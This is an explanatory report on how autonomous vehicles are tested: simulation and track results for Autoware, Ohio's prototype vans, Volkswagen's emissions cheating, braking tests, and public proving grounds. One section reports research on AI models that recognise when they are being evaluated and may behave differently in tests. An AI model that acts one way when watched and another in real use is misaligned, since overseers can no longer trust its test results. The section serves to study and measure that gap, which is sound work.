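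The researchers ran the full competency test only in simulation, and gave the software exact information about the position of everything around it. The software was Autoware, the open-source system that passed 6 of the 14 skills. (The 2025 paper gave six in its summary and eight in its text, but the 2026 results give six throughout.)

Autoware never hit a pedestrian who was using a crosswalk. When a pedestrian walking along the roadside suddenly crossed where there was no crosswalk, it crashed in 79% of runs. In 71% of runs it collided with an oncoming car that drifted into its lane, and in 56% with a car turning left across its path. Autoware was given the positions of the other road users, so failure to detect them can't explain these crashes.

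The detailed records help explain these results. Autoware did not steer away from the oncoming car in any of its 153 runs. In the runs without a collision, the other car either missed it on its own or never came close. In 102 of the 165 collisions with left-turning cars, Autoware continued at about 11 mph after the other car began to turn. In most of these 102, it started braking about two seconds later, and in 23 it didn't brake at all. An engineer could act on this information, and an outside examiner can get it just by measuring how the vehicle moves.

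A regulator would learn more from the collision rates and near misses than from the score of six, because pass and fail are much cruder measures. Autoware failed at turning left across traffic because it collided in 7 of 273 runs, and that counts the same as hitting the pedestrian in most runs. It passed when another car strayed into its lane from alongside, although in 31 of 108 runs it ended up partly beside that car. It also passed at following another vehicle, although it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind while cruising and the researchers consider about 1 to 2 seconds normal. A robotaxi that left such a long gap would irritate the drivers behind it.

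### Estimating a crash rate from rare events

The Driving Intelligence Test relies on importance sampling, which makes dangerous moves more common in simulated traffic and then corrects the crash rate. The correction works like this:

Estimated crash rate = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

Here n is the number of simulated runs. For each run, c is 1 if the AV crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The weight, w, is the probability of that run's traffic in ordinary driving divided by its probability in the test.

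Suppose that in ordinary driving one passing car in 10,000 cuts in dangerously, and the tester raises this to one in ten. Each run with a dangerous cut-in has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/10, or 0.001. In 10,000 runs, the AV meets about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins. If it crashes in 50 of them, their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 10,000 gives a rate of 5 crashes per million passing cars. With ordinary traffic, the tester would need about 10 million runs to see 50 crashes.

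But suppose the AV also crashes once when the passing car does nothing unusual. Such encounters are slightly rarer in the test than in ordinary driving, so this run has a weight of about 1.1. The estimate rises from 5 to about 116 per million, and nearly all of it comes from that one crash. Importance sampling is therefore most efficient when the tester has correctly guessed where the AV is weak.

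To make that guess, Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver in place of the AV. At each moment, the simulator estimates how likely nearby vehicles are to make each possible move, and how likely that move would be to cause a crash if a human were driving the AV. It then makes the vehicle that poses the greatest danger more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. A run's weight is the product of the ratios at every moment. An AV that fails where a human wouldn't will still crash in the simulation, but the test may need many more runs to measure how often.

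The correction also restores only the frequencies in the simulator, which may differ from those on real roads. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the simulated ones, the true risk from cut-ins is twice the estimate. The researchers gave each simulated human driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, then adjusted the error rates so that the mix of crashes resembled the real mix. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This is encouraging, though some agreement is expected after the adjustment. Simulators may be especially weak on pedestrians. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on how simulated tests differ from real ones, lists 50 studies on the realism of traffic but only 12 on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

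Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million. Even if the simulator is wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware crashes far more often than human drivers. But the experiment wasn't a demanding test of importance sampling, because a system that crashes every 330 miles would soon crash in ordinary simulated traffic too. Importance sampling matters much more for a vehicle that crashes once in several hundred thousand miles, and the October papers don't test one.

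The laps also exposed faults that nobody had planned to test for. On a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around a car that was edging in. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a scripted test could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. At a junction, the software stopped halfway through a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The manual already listed this limitation, but the laps showed that it blocked the traffic behind.

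### Putting virtual traffic around a real car

An examiner can't fill a real track with reckless drivers, and coordinating dozens of robotic dummies would be very difficult. Mcity instead uses mixed reality, in which a real car drives on an empty track while a computer surrounds it with virtual traffic.

The simulator contains a copy of Mcity's roads, updated continuously with the real car's position and the state of the real traffic lights. Virtual vehicles respond to the car's movements, and the simulator continually sends the car information about them so that it brakes or steers on the physical course. If the car hits a virtual vehicle, nothing is damaged and the test can be repeated.

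The simulator can draw virtual vehicles into the images from the car's camera, so that the software has to recognise them, or it can send the software a list of where every vehicle is. The researchers used the list for their laps with Autoware, which ran on a converted Lincoln sedan. In one encounter, the Lincoln had a green light when a virtual car ran the red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed but still hit it. The encounter tested the software's decision and the car's real response, but not whether the car could have detected the other vehicle.

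Altering the sensor data, as Waabi does with its self-driving trucks, tests more of the system. Each change takes a few milliseconds while the truck is moving. The truck has to detect simulated hazards such as children darting out from behind parked cars, debris in a lane, and an emergency vehicle with flashing lights suddenly appearing ahead (Automotive Testing Technology International, 2025). The results still depend on how realistic the altered data are. If a virtual child is easier to detect than a real one, the truck will look safer than it is. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes tests that connect a real vehicle to a wholly simulated scene for leaving out sensor noise and changing light. According to the paper, mixed reality partly solves this problem because most of what the sensors detect is real.

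The University of Michigan's *Augmented reality at U-M improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018) reported that augmented reality could speed up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times and cut additional costs almost to zero. The saving depends on how rare the dangerous events are and how much more often the simulator produces them. The estimate also leaves out the work of getting virtual traffic into someone else's vehicle.

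Liu and colleagues present both of their tests as black-box tests. A dummy on a track fits that description, because any car with working sensors can detect it. Virtual traffic is a problem for an independent examiner because it requires a connection to the car's computer. The examiner wouldn't need to know how the software is designed, but a robotaxi company would have to provide that connection.

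### What the Michigan team simulated and what it drove

| Test | Vehicle and setting | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Competency Test | Autoware in simulation | 783 cases, three runs each | Passed 6 of 14 skills |
| Driving Intelligence Test | Autoware in simulation | About 3,500 laps | 3.01 crashes per thousand miles |
| Behavioral Competency Test | Tesla Model 3 on the Mcity track, with dummies | 10 cases, covering 2 skills | No collisions |
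| Driving Intelligence Test | Lincoln running Autoware on the Mcity track, with virtual traffic | Several laps | Several virtual crashes, no crash rate |

Both headline figures come from simulation. The researchers describe the track tests as demonstrations that the method works with real vehicles, and say they lacked the resources for more.

The Tesla tests used a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road outside a crosswalk. Each dummy stood on a motorised platform low enough for a car to drive over. The researchers attached a precise satellite receiver to the Tesla so that the platforms could start at the right moment, but sent the car no information. They ran five cases for each skill, with at least one at every risk level, and the Tesla stopped or slowed in time in all ten.

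This is a respectable result, but it rests on only ten cases. A car that failed 10% of such cases would still pass ten in a row 35% of the time. The Tesla ran version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which needed a supervising driver, so the car wasn't an AV. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues reported the same test, so the software was well over a year old when the new results came out.

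No robotaxi developer's system appears in the results, and Liu and McGuire didn't name the commercial systems in which they found deficiencies. The published evidence therefore shows that the assessment can find many faults in a weak system. It doesn't yet show whether the assessment would find the remaining faults in a good one, such as Waymo's failure with school buses, which aren't part of any of the 14 skills.

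### Four ways to stage the same scene

The University of Waterloo in Canada and the AAA motoring club compared the alternatives more directly. In *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing*, Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues (2020) tested the university's automated vehicle, nicknamed the "UW Moose", in six scenarios involving pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. They used four modes of testing: real people and cars on a closed course, dummies and robotic stand-ins on a closed course, mixed reality, and pure simulation.

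They judged the modes on eight criteria. Three concern the quality of the result: realism, control over the scene, and accuracy and precision. Four are practical: cost, safety, how quickly testers can change a scene, and how easily they can run many scenes. The last is whether the tester needs access to the driving system's internals.

The example of a pedestrian stepping into the road shows why no mode is best at everything. A real person moves naturally but can't safely step out at the last moment or repeat a movement exactly. A dummy can be hit and repeats its movement closely, but someone has to build and reset the scene. A virtual pedestrian can appear in a thousand positions in a morning, but the tester has to feed it into the car's software and may learn nothing about whether the sensors would detect a real one.

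Antkiewicz and colleagues end with twelve recommendations for choosing a mode, and advise developers to combine modes. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) notes that these recommendations are fairly general and come from the team's experience with six scenarios. An examiner can't use them to determine which mode would give a valid result for a particular test. That would require measuring how far each simulator departs from reality, and for many kinds of simulation nobody had a suitable measure. Waymo's practice of repeating about 70 simulated scenarios on a track is one way to check this for a single system.

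### Ohio's track tests

A project led by Ohio's transport department shows what physical tests can reveal about a vehicle before it goes on the road. The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) describes how engineers fitted open-source driving software to ordinary cars and vans, tested them on closed courses, and then drove them on country roads with a trained crew on board.

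Testing began in early 2022 with a Ford sedan running an earlier version of Autoware at the Transportation Research Center, a proving ground in East Liberty. The first round checked basic functions, such as whether the car could locate itself and detect objects. The second round added other road users and junctions.

The first round revealed that the driver could switch on the driving system even when nearly all its components were out of action. The engineers added software to check that the sensors were working before the system started and while it ran. Michigan's simulated tests couldn't have found this fault, because they gave Autoware perfect information and had no sensors that could fail.

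The car detected objects only about 40 metres away, too close to stop from speeds above 35 mph. It was very unreliable at recognising traffic lights. Its single laser scanner was mounted where it couldn't detect anything as small as a child. The team limited the car to 35 mph and let it drive itself on public roads only in good weather, and the crew switched the system off when other vehicles or pedestrians were present.

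For the next stage, the team chose Apollo, open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu, partly because it could operate above 35 mph. On the track, Apollo couldn't avoid stationary obstacles above that speed. It detected cars and adults from about 50 metres, but children and large truck trailers from only about 25. Under the braking assumptions in the EU rules, a vehicle needs about 24 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 56 metres from 55 mph. A van that first detected a child 25 metres away would therefore have almost no margin at 35 mph and couldn't stop in time at 55 mph.

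The engineers also found problems with the van's handling. When another vehicle was alongside during a lane change, the van drifted towards it. When a driver switched the system on at speed, it could jerk the steering wheel. On bends the van stayed in its lane but went so fast that the crew "felt like the vehicle was going to leave the road". This last fault might not show up in a test that counts only collisions.

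The team still sent the vans onto public roads, including some with 55 and 60 mph limits, because passing the tests wasn't a condition for doing so. Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* that the main aim was to find a safe operational design domain. The crews then used the results as rules for when to switch the system on and off. A dashboard light also showed which traffic signal colour the software had detected, so that a driver could step in if it was wrong.

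The three vehicles covered 3,822 miles in this stage, 68% of them in automated mode, without a safety incident. The distance is far too short to say much about crash rates, and the crews took over often, especially around traffic and pedestrians in towns. The record therefore doesn't show that the software was safe, though it suggests that the crews used the track results well.

Driving on public roads revealed local problems. The digital map for one route showed traffic lights at a junction that had a stop sign. On hilly, wooded stretches the vans sometimes lost their satellite signal. Other drivers often exceeded the speed limit, while the vans tried to keep to it. The team lowered the vans' speed on one steep hill where driveways joined the road and visibility was poor. A proving ground could reproduce any of these conditions once someone knew about them, but the crews had to drive the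 routes to discover them.

### Which risks a course exposes

The ratings below are for a closed course with soft dummies, virtual traffic and a cooperative developer. They are based on the Michigan and Ohio results and on what went wrong for Uber, Cruise and Waymo on public roads.

| Risk | Does a course reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Poor braking or detection | Well | Testers can measure the distance at which a real vehicle notices a dummy and stops. In Ohio this exposed the short range for children. Results apply only to the speeds, light and weather tested. |
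| Sensor faults | Partly | Testers can disconnect or cover a sensor and see whether the vehicle stops safely. A lens that gets dirty or slips out of line over months of service is harder to reproduce. |
| Known conflicts, such as cut-ins and jaywalkers | Well | Testers can repeat the scene at many speeds and distances. A track test would probably have caught Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers. |
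| Rare interactions | Partly | Random virtual traffic can produce surprises, as it did on Mcity's roundabout, but only from behaviour the simulator can generate. Cruise's fault appeared after the collision, when many tests would already have stopped. |
| Remote assistance | Partly | Testers can make a vehicle ask for help and time the reply. A planned request to a prepared agent says little about mistakes on a busy shift, such as the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus. |
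| Fleet-wide faults | Not at all | One vehicle may expose a software fault, but a course can't show hundreds of vehicles meeting the same problem at once across a city, or the traffic they would block. |
| Behaviour around emergency crews | Partly | Testers can stage sirens, cones and an officer's hand signals. Real crews improvise, and may stand where a passing van hides them. Ohio's first road tests couldn't fill the gap, because drivers had orders to switch the system off near emergency vehicles. |

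## Whether systems behave in a test as they do outside it

A controlled test predicts how a system will behave in public only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A maker can cheat by building a product that detects the test and behaves differently during it. A maker can also honestly tune a product to a published test and pay less attention to situations the test leaves out. Some AI models can also recognise a test even though nobody designed them to.

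### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised that the diesel engine they were designing for the American market couldn't meet a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and still attract enough customers. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that its engineers instead wrote software to recognise the official speed patterns. The software ran the emissions controls well enough to meet the limit during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

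In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' Volkswagens. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel isn't turned in laboratory tests. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

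A small road study began to expose the scheme. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the study, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit on every route except the mountain one, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

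Both Volkswagens had passed the official test cycle in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, a state regulator with no reason to favour Volkswagen. One emitted about half the permitted amount and the other even less. The regulator had measured the cars accurately and still got a misleading result.

The university's road measurements showed the gap but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. The measurements led state and federal regulators to question Volkswagen for more than a year, while its staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators got an answer only after they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the California board that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. The company had sold about 585,000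 cars with such software in the United States, including Audis and Porsches. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the company had agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

A European Commission working group was already drafting road tests for type approval, according to ICCT (2014), which studied 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. The EU began to require these tests for new models in 2017, alongside the laboratory test. The US Environmental Protection Agency added checks designed to find software like Volkswagen's, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

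Investigators did not report test-detecting software at Uber, Cruise or Waymo. An AV developer would also have less to gain from such software than a carmaker would in an emissions test, because crashes are much harder to hide than exhaust gas. But cautious driving makes trips longer, so a company could be tempted to make its cars slower and more careful on a test course than they are with paying passengers.

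### Cars tuned to a published braking test

Automatic emergency braking shows what happens when honest makers know the test in advance. It only helps a human driver, so the cars that have it aren't AVs, but there are years of results from both tracks and roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used to rate the systems by driving cars toward a dummy car at 12 and 25 mph. By the end of 2022, every car it tested earned the top rating.

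IIHS then raised the speeds to 31, 37 and 43 mph and added a motorcycle dummy and a real lorry trailer. IIHS (2024) reported that only one of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good rating, and four were rated poor. In tests the AAA motoring club reported in *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), three of the four cars that had avoided a stationary dummy car at lower speeds also avoided it at 45 mph, but none of the three did at 55 mph.

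The faster tests are also physically harder, so these results don't prove that makers had tuned their cars to the old test. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly five times as far to stop from 55 mph as from 25. Testing with a different target at the same speed is a better way to look for tuning.

Researchers from IIHS and the Canadian government tested five cars that all had the top rating under the old front crash prevention test. If their makers had tuned them narrowly to the standard dummy car, the cars should have done worse with real vehicles. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that the cars warned of a collision in about nine out of ten trials with the standard dummy, and about as often with a real saloon, SUV and pickup. But they warned in fewer than eight out of ten trials with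 a school bus, fire engine or lorry trailer, and in only about seven out of ten with motorcycle dummies.

Crashes on public roads followed the same pattern. In a study of more than 160,000 crashes, cars with these systems had 53% fewer rear-end collisions with passenger vehicles, but only 38% fewer with lorries and 41% fewer with motorcycles. The systems' success on the track therefore carried over to the road, but less well for the types of vehicle the test had left out. This could be because makers concentrated on the test or because motorcycles and lorries are harder to detect.

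Lighting made an even bigger difference. In IIHS's daylight tests of pedestrian braking, the share of vehicles with the top rating rose from one in five to nearly half in two years. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the systems reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight, but made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. When IIHS repeated its daytime test in the dark, most of the cars did worse. A Volkswagen that relied only on radar did equally well in both, but it had performed worst in daylight.

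Even a night test can miss failures that appear under other night conditions. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a later study in which researchers varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. A Honda with the second-highest night rating hit the dummy in 84% of runs. Neither the Honda nor a Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes. A Subaru with the highest night rating avoided the dummy in every run but one. A good test result can therefore hold up under new conditions, but an examiner has to change the conditions to find out whether it does.

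Carmakers also respond when the test gets harder. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that three of the first ten vehicles tested at higher speeds earned a good or acceptable rating, compared with 22 of the next 30 ten months later. The second group included different and often more expensive models, so the comparison exaggerates how much any one model improved. AASHTO Journal reported that cars in AAA's tests avoided none of the night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2019 and 60% in 2025. Unlike Volkswagen's trick, this kind of tuning makes the roads safer, but a top rating is misleading when people assume it covers speeds, lighting or road users that nobody tested.

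AI developers face a similar temptation with published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Fortune (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model gave hardly any detail about one internal test of false statements and omitted even the number of questions.

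### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the code that detected an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests during training without its developer intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It matters most in tests of whether a model would deceive people or help with something harmful, because a model that behaves well only when tested would look safer than it is.

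The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and scored the record by the share of "test" answers. For each model, they then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

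Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit because models asked whether a session is a test or real use might not raise the question unprompted, though they couldn't check that the models answered honestly. The results also depend on the choice of records. Every model rated sessions from one of Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than sessions from other companies' models, so a study with a different mixture could rank the models differently.

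Researchers can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also look for signs in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from tests of the company's Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness in its newer Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

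None of these percentages measures how often a model behaves differently because of the test. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their responses mentioned a test. This link alone doesn't show that recognising the test caused the refusals.

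Experiments that change a model's internal activity are better evidence of cause. Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened the activity associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites evidence that what a model learns about tests during training may make it act more safely in them even when it never mentions being tested. A low rate of such comments is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves the same way outside tests.

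*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring whether openly available models are aware of being tested. It found only one statistically significant correlation out of 15, so a high score on one measure does not reliably predict a high score on another. A tester who reports a single figure for awareness may have measured something that has little to do with how the model behaves.

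The uncertainty already affects what testers are willing to conclude. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes limiting safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises than in conditions like ordinary use. That seems right, because if nobody has measured the difference, a good result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use than of how it behaves in tests.

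### Which remedies need a public tester

**Secret or randomised scenarios** make both cheating and tuning harder. Volkswagen's software depended on speed patterns that the regulators had published. A developer can randomise its own tests, or keep some scenarios from the engineers who write the software, but people outside the company can't check that the engineers never saw them. A secret test therefore needs an independent examiner if the public is to rely on it. The examiner can be a private body such as IIHS, which found the problem with reflective clothing by changing its own test.

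Secrecy helps less with AI models, because a new test can still look like a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model given such work could therefore reasonably suspect a test, even if the examiner had kept the questions secret.

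Surprise road checks would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating years earlier, and they needn't be expensive. Anyone who can rent a car and the instruments can measure its exhaust. A robotaxi is harder to check, because an examiner who rides as an ordinary passenger would need the car's records to see what the software detected. A developer should make unannounced checks on its own fleet, but a public authority is needed to demand the records from an unwilling company and to keep its cars off the road if its response is unsatisfactory.

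Comparing test results with in-service data is the most widely useful remedy, since it can reveal a gap whatever the cause. IIHS found from police reports that pedestrian braking made no difference on unlit roads, and then built a night test. However, the evidence comes after people have been hurt. For vehicles, public crash reports let outsiders make the comparison without the maker's help, although the maker has much better data on near misses.

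Developers of AI models have most of the evidence about ordinary use. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. This check is easy for a company that already has the records, but the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without saying so. A public tester can make a smaller comparison. AISI used records of its own staff working with Anthropic's coding tool, so it had examples of real use without having to ask Anthropic for customers' conversations. Testers can use such records to judge whether a staged coding task looks realistic, but not to learn how the model behaves with the public.

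## Who has used public vehicle and drone test sites, and who has gained

Supporters of public test grounds expect public money to produce results the public can use. American governments have supported vehicle and drone test sites for about a decade, long enough to check whether this has happened. For each site, the useful questions are who pays, who uses the test time, who sees the data, and which public decisions the results have changed.

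### The ten proving grounds designated in 2017

In November 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation invited applications for a national network of AV proving grounds. Its *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) allowed test tracks, race tracks, city centres, highway corridors and campuses to apply. Each applicant had to appoint a safety officer and commit to sharing its approach to safety and the safety data from its tests. The chosen sites would form a "Community of Practice" and share what they learned with one another and the public. Their safety officers would meet every quarter.

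Designation brought no federal money, and the department asked sites to share only data that were neither proprietary nor confidential. Companies that test prototypes usually want their results kept private, so a site could have kept its promise to share data while revealing almost nothing about how any vehicle performed.

The department received 64 applications, and Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx designated ten sites on January 19, 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration. The list from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) includes ACM in Michigan, GoMentum Station in California, the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the North Carolina Turnpike Authority.

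According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's report to Congress, *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*, none of the ten proving grounds went on to sign the data-sharing agreement or any other agreement with the department, none gave it test data or best practices, and the community of practice never formed.

The report came from the Trump administration, which had inherited the program and saw no need for it. Its officials argued that private companies were already investing tens of billions of dollars in AVs without federal help. They also objected that Foxx had given no reasons for choosing these ten sites over other highly rated ones. They therefore had little reason to press the sites for data, and the report mentions no attempt to do so. They acknowledged in the report that the department had directed no federal activities, benefits or support to the ten sites. Although the report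 is good evidence that the program produced nothing, it only weakly supports the claim that the sites refused to share data.

The department withdrew the designations in a policy document called *Automated Vehicles 3.0*. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also titled *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018), dates the document to October 4, 2018. The department said it did not intend to "pick winners and losers" among proving grounds, according to ITS Digest's *USDOT Releases AV 3.0*.

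### Michigan's $67 million track

The sites lost no federal grants when they lost their federal title, and those with state or local backing could continue. ACM is the best documented of them because the news organisation Bridge Michigan obtained its financial records through public-records requests.

In its application for the federal designation (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020), ACM described a place for the safe testing, validation and self-certification of connected and automated vehicles. It also planned to speed up voluntary standards and provide education. In *Gov. Snyder and Michigan celebrate American Center for Mobility groundbreaking* (2016), the State of Michigan also promised a global centre for testing, education and product development.

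Creating jobs was a stated aim from the start. When the state approved nearly $3 million in start-up money in March 2016, the head of the Michigan Economic Development Corporation spoke of the need to "create more and better jobs". According to a Bridge Michigan article about ACM's debts, early backers had projected that a $90 million investment could create 7,800 jobs in the region, about 2,000 of them at the site.

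Michigan has since put at least $67 million into the project, roughly the sum of a $15 million start-up loan, a later $35 million loan, and $17.6 million that the state transport department spent turning unused roads into a test track. By 2022 ACM had also collected $27.1 million from companies, including $5 million each from Toyota, Hyundai and the car-parts supplier Visteon.

The state had expected grants to cover about $60 million of ACM's costs at the start and to grow from there, but they brought in $20 million through 2021 and only $3.4 million over the next three years. Bridge Michigan also reported that the ten designated proving grounds were to share $20 million in federal funding but then lost it. This doesn't match what the department told applicants in its solicitation, which was that a designation was not an award of federal money.

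In 2022, ACM asked the state to forgive the $15 million loan, as the contract allowed, and the state did. ACM then had two years of operating losses, and auditors warned that it might have to consider bankruptcy if the state didn't also forgive the $35 million loan. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan sank $35M into mobility center. Debt could cripple it, boosters say* reports that the state is now asking for $1.62 million a year, slightly more than ACM's 2025 surplus of $1.59 million. Even without interest, repaying the loan at that rate would take more than 21 years.

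ACM's treasurer, Paul Krutko, says the founders never intended the centre to make money. The state's development agency replies that the contract clearly requires repayment. Both sides say they are still talking.

### Who uses the track, and for what

The American Center for Mobility (2026) reports 5,596 hours of track testing in 2025, and Bridge Michigan reports that customers booked the track on 229 days. That is more than 24 hours of testing per booked day, so the center presumably adds together the hours of customers who use different parts of the site at once. Both figures suggest a busy track, but neither separates AV testing from other work, so outsiders can't tell how much AV testing public money supports.

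In Concentrate's *American Center for Mobility marks 10 years of evolution and innovation*, Reuben Sarkar, who ran ACM from 2020 until this spring, says driverless cars proved much harder to develop at a reasonable cost than the industry had expected. When AV companies slowed down, ACM broadened its work to include cybersecurity and sustainability, starting in 2022.

Companies can now use the American Center for Mobility's campus to test headlamps and emergency brakes, or to check that electric vehicles work with different chargers. The center also rents out the campus for product launches, conferences and video shoots. It says its engineering services cover conventional vehicles as well as automated ones. One resident company, Motmot, tests underwater robots in the site's water pipes, according to the center's *News*. Robots from another, Snowbotix, clear the campus's snow in winter and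 mow its grass in summer.

AV testing continues alongside these other uses. Bridge Michigan mentions robotaxis and automated trucks, and some of the largest tenants are developing heavy driverless trucks. Renting out the rest of the site is sensible, since an idle track earns nothing. The state offers grants to companies that test at ACM, so public money may be paying for some bookings as well as the track.

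ACM's campus may also host a data and research centre that the University of Michigan plans with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. The university began reconsidering the campus after local opposition to another site nearby.

### What Michigan got for its money

ACM has fallen far short of the 2,000 jobs its backers projected for the site. Ann Arbor SPARK's *At 10 Years Old, American Center for Mobility Is a Proving Ground* (2026) reports that more than 90 people from customers and partner organisations work on the campus. ACM's own employees would add to that number, but surely not enough to close the gap. Jobs off the site are harder to count. Subaru, an early customer, planned a research centre in the area because of the track, but built it outside Ypsilanti Township, in another Michigan township in the next county.

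ACM says it has generated $3 million in state and local taxes and similar payments, though the township has exempted it from most taxes until the end of 2031. It also says it has attracted $100 million in "matching funds", but this includes federal research grants and customer fees, so private companies have invested much less than that.

The companies that use the track have gained most clearly. Sarkar says they can spend more on their products because they don't have to build their own test sites. The founder of Snowbotix says working at ACM has sped up development far beyond what the company could have managed alone. Both are sympathetic sources, quoted in a news series funded partly by Ann Arbor SPARK, the development group that Krutko heads. Still, the benefit is plausible, because few start-ups could afford such a site.

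The public has learned much less. ACM describes its testing as "largely confidential", and Ann Arbor SPARK writes that "most of it, by design, you will never hear about". Their tenth-anniversary announcements give figures for visitors, tours and events but don't mention any safety fault found or regulation changed as a result of testing. Testing at ACM may well have prevented crashes, since a customer could have found a dangerous fault there and quietly fixed it, but taxpayers have no way of knowing whether this happened.

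ACM may outlast its rivals. Krutko told Bridge Michigan that it still offers full testing capabilities, while the other nine sites designated in 2017 have become more limited. He has an interest in saying so, but GoMentum's position is precarious, given the plan to build housing on its site. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, thinks some test sites could close. He says developers can run many more tests in simulation and eventually have to move from the track to real roads.

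### Why some vehicle results become public

The public has learned far more from other track tests. Mcity's tests of Autoware and Ohio's tests of its own vans both led to detailed public reports of what went wrong. In both cases, a public body chose to run the tests and wanted to report the results. When companies brought their own vehicles to Mcity, its managers kept the details private, much as ACM does.

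Who commissions a test affects what people learn from it more than whether the track is publicly owned. When a university rents its track to a carmaker, the carmaker decides what to publish. A state that wants to know how a vehicle behaves has to commission the test itself or make disclosure a condition of access.

Even published test results may not affect decisions about who can use the road. Singapore's regulator considers test results, but no such decision depended on the tests at Mcity or in Ohio.

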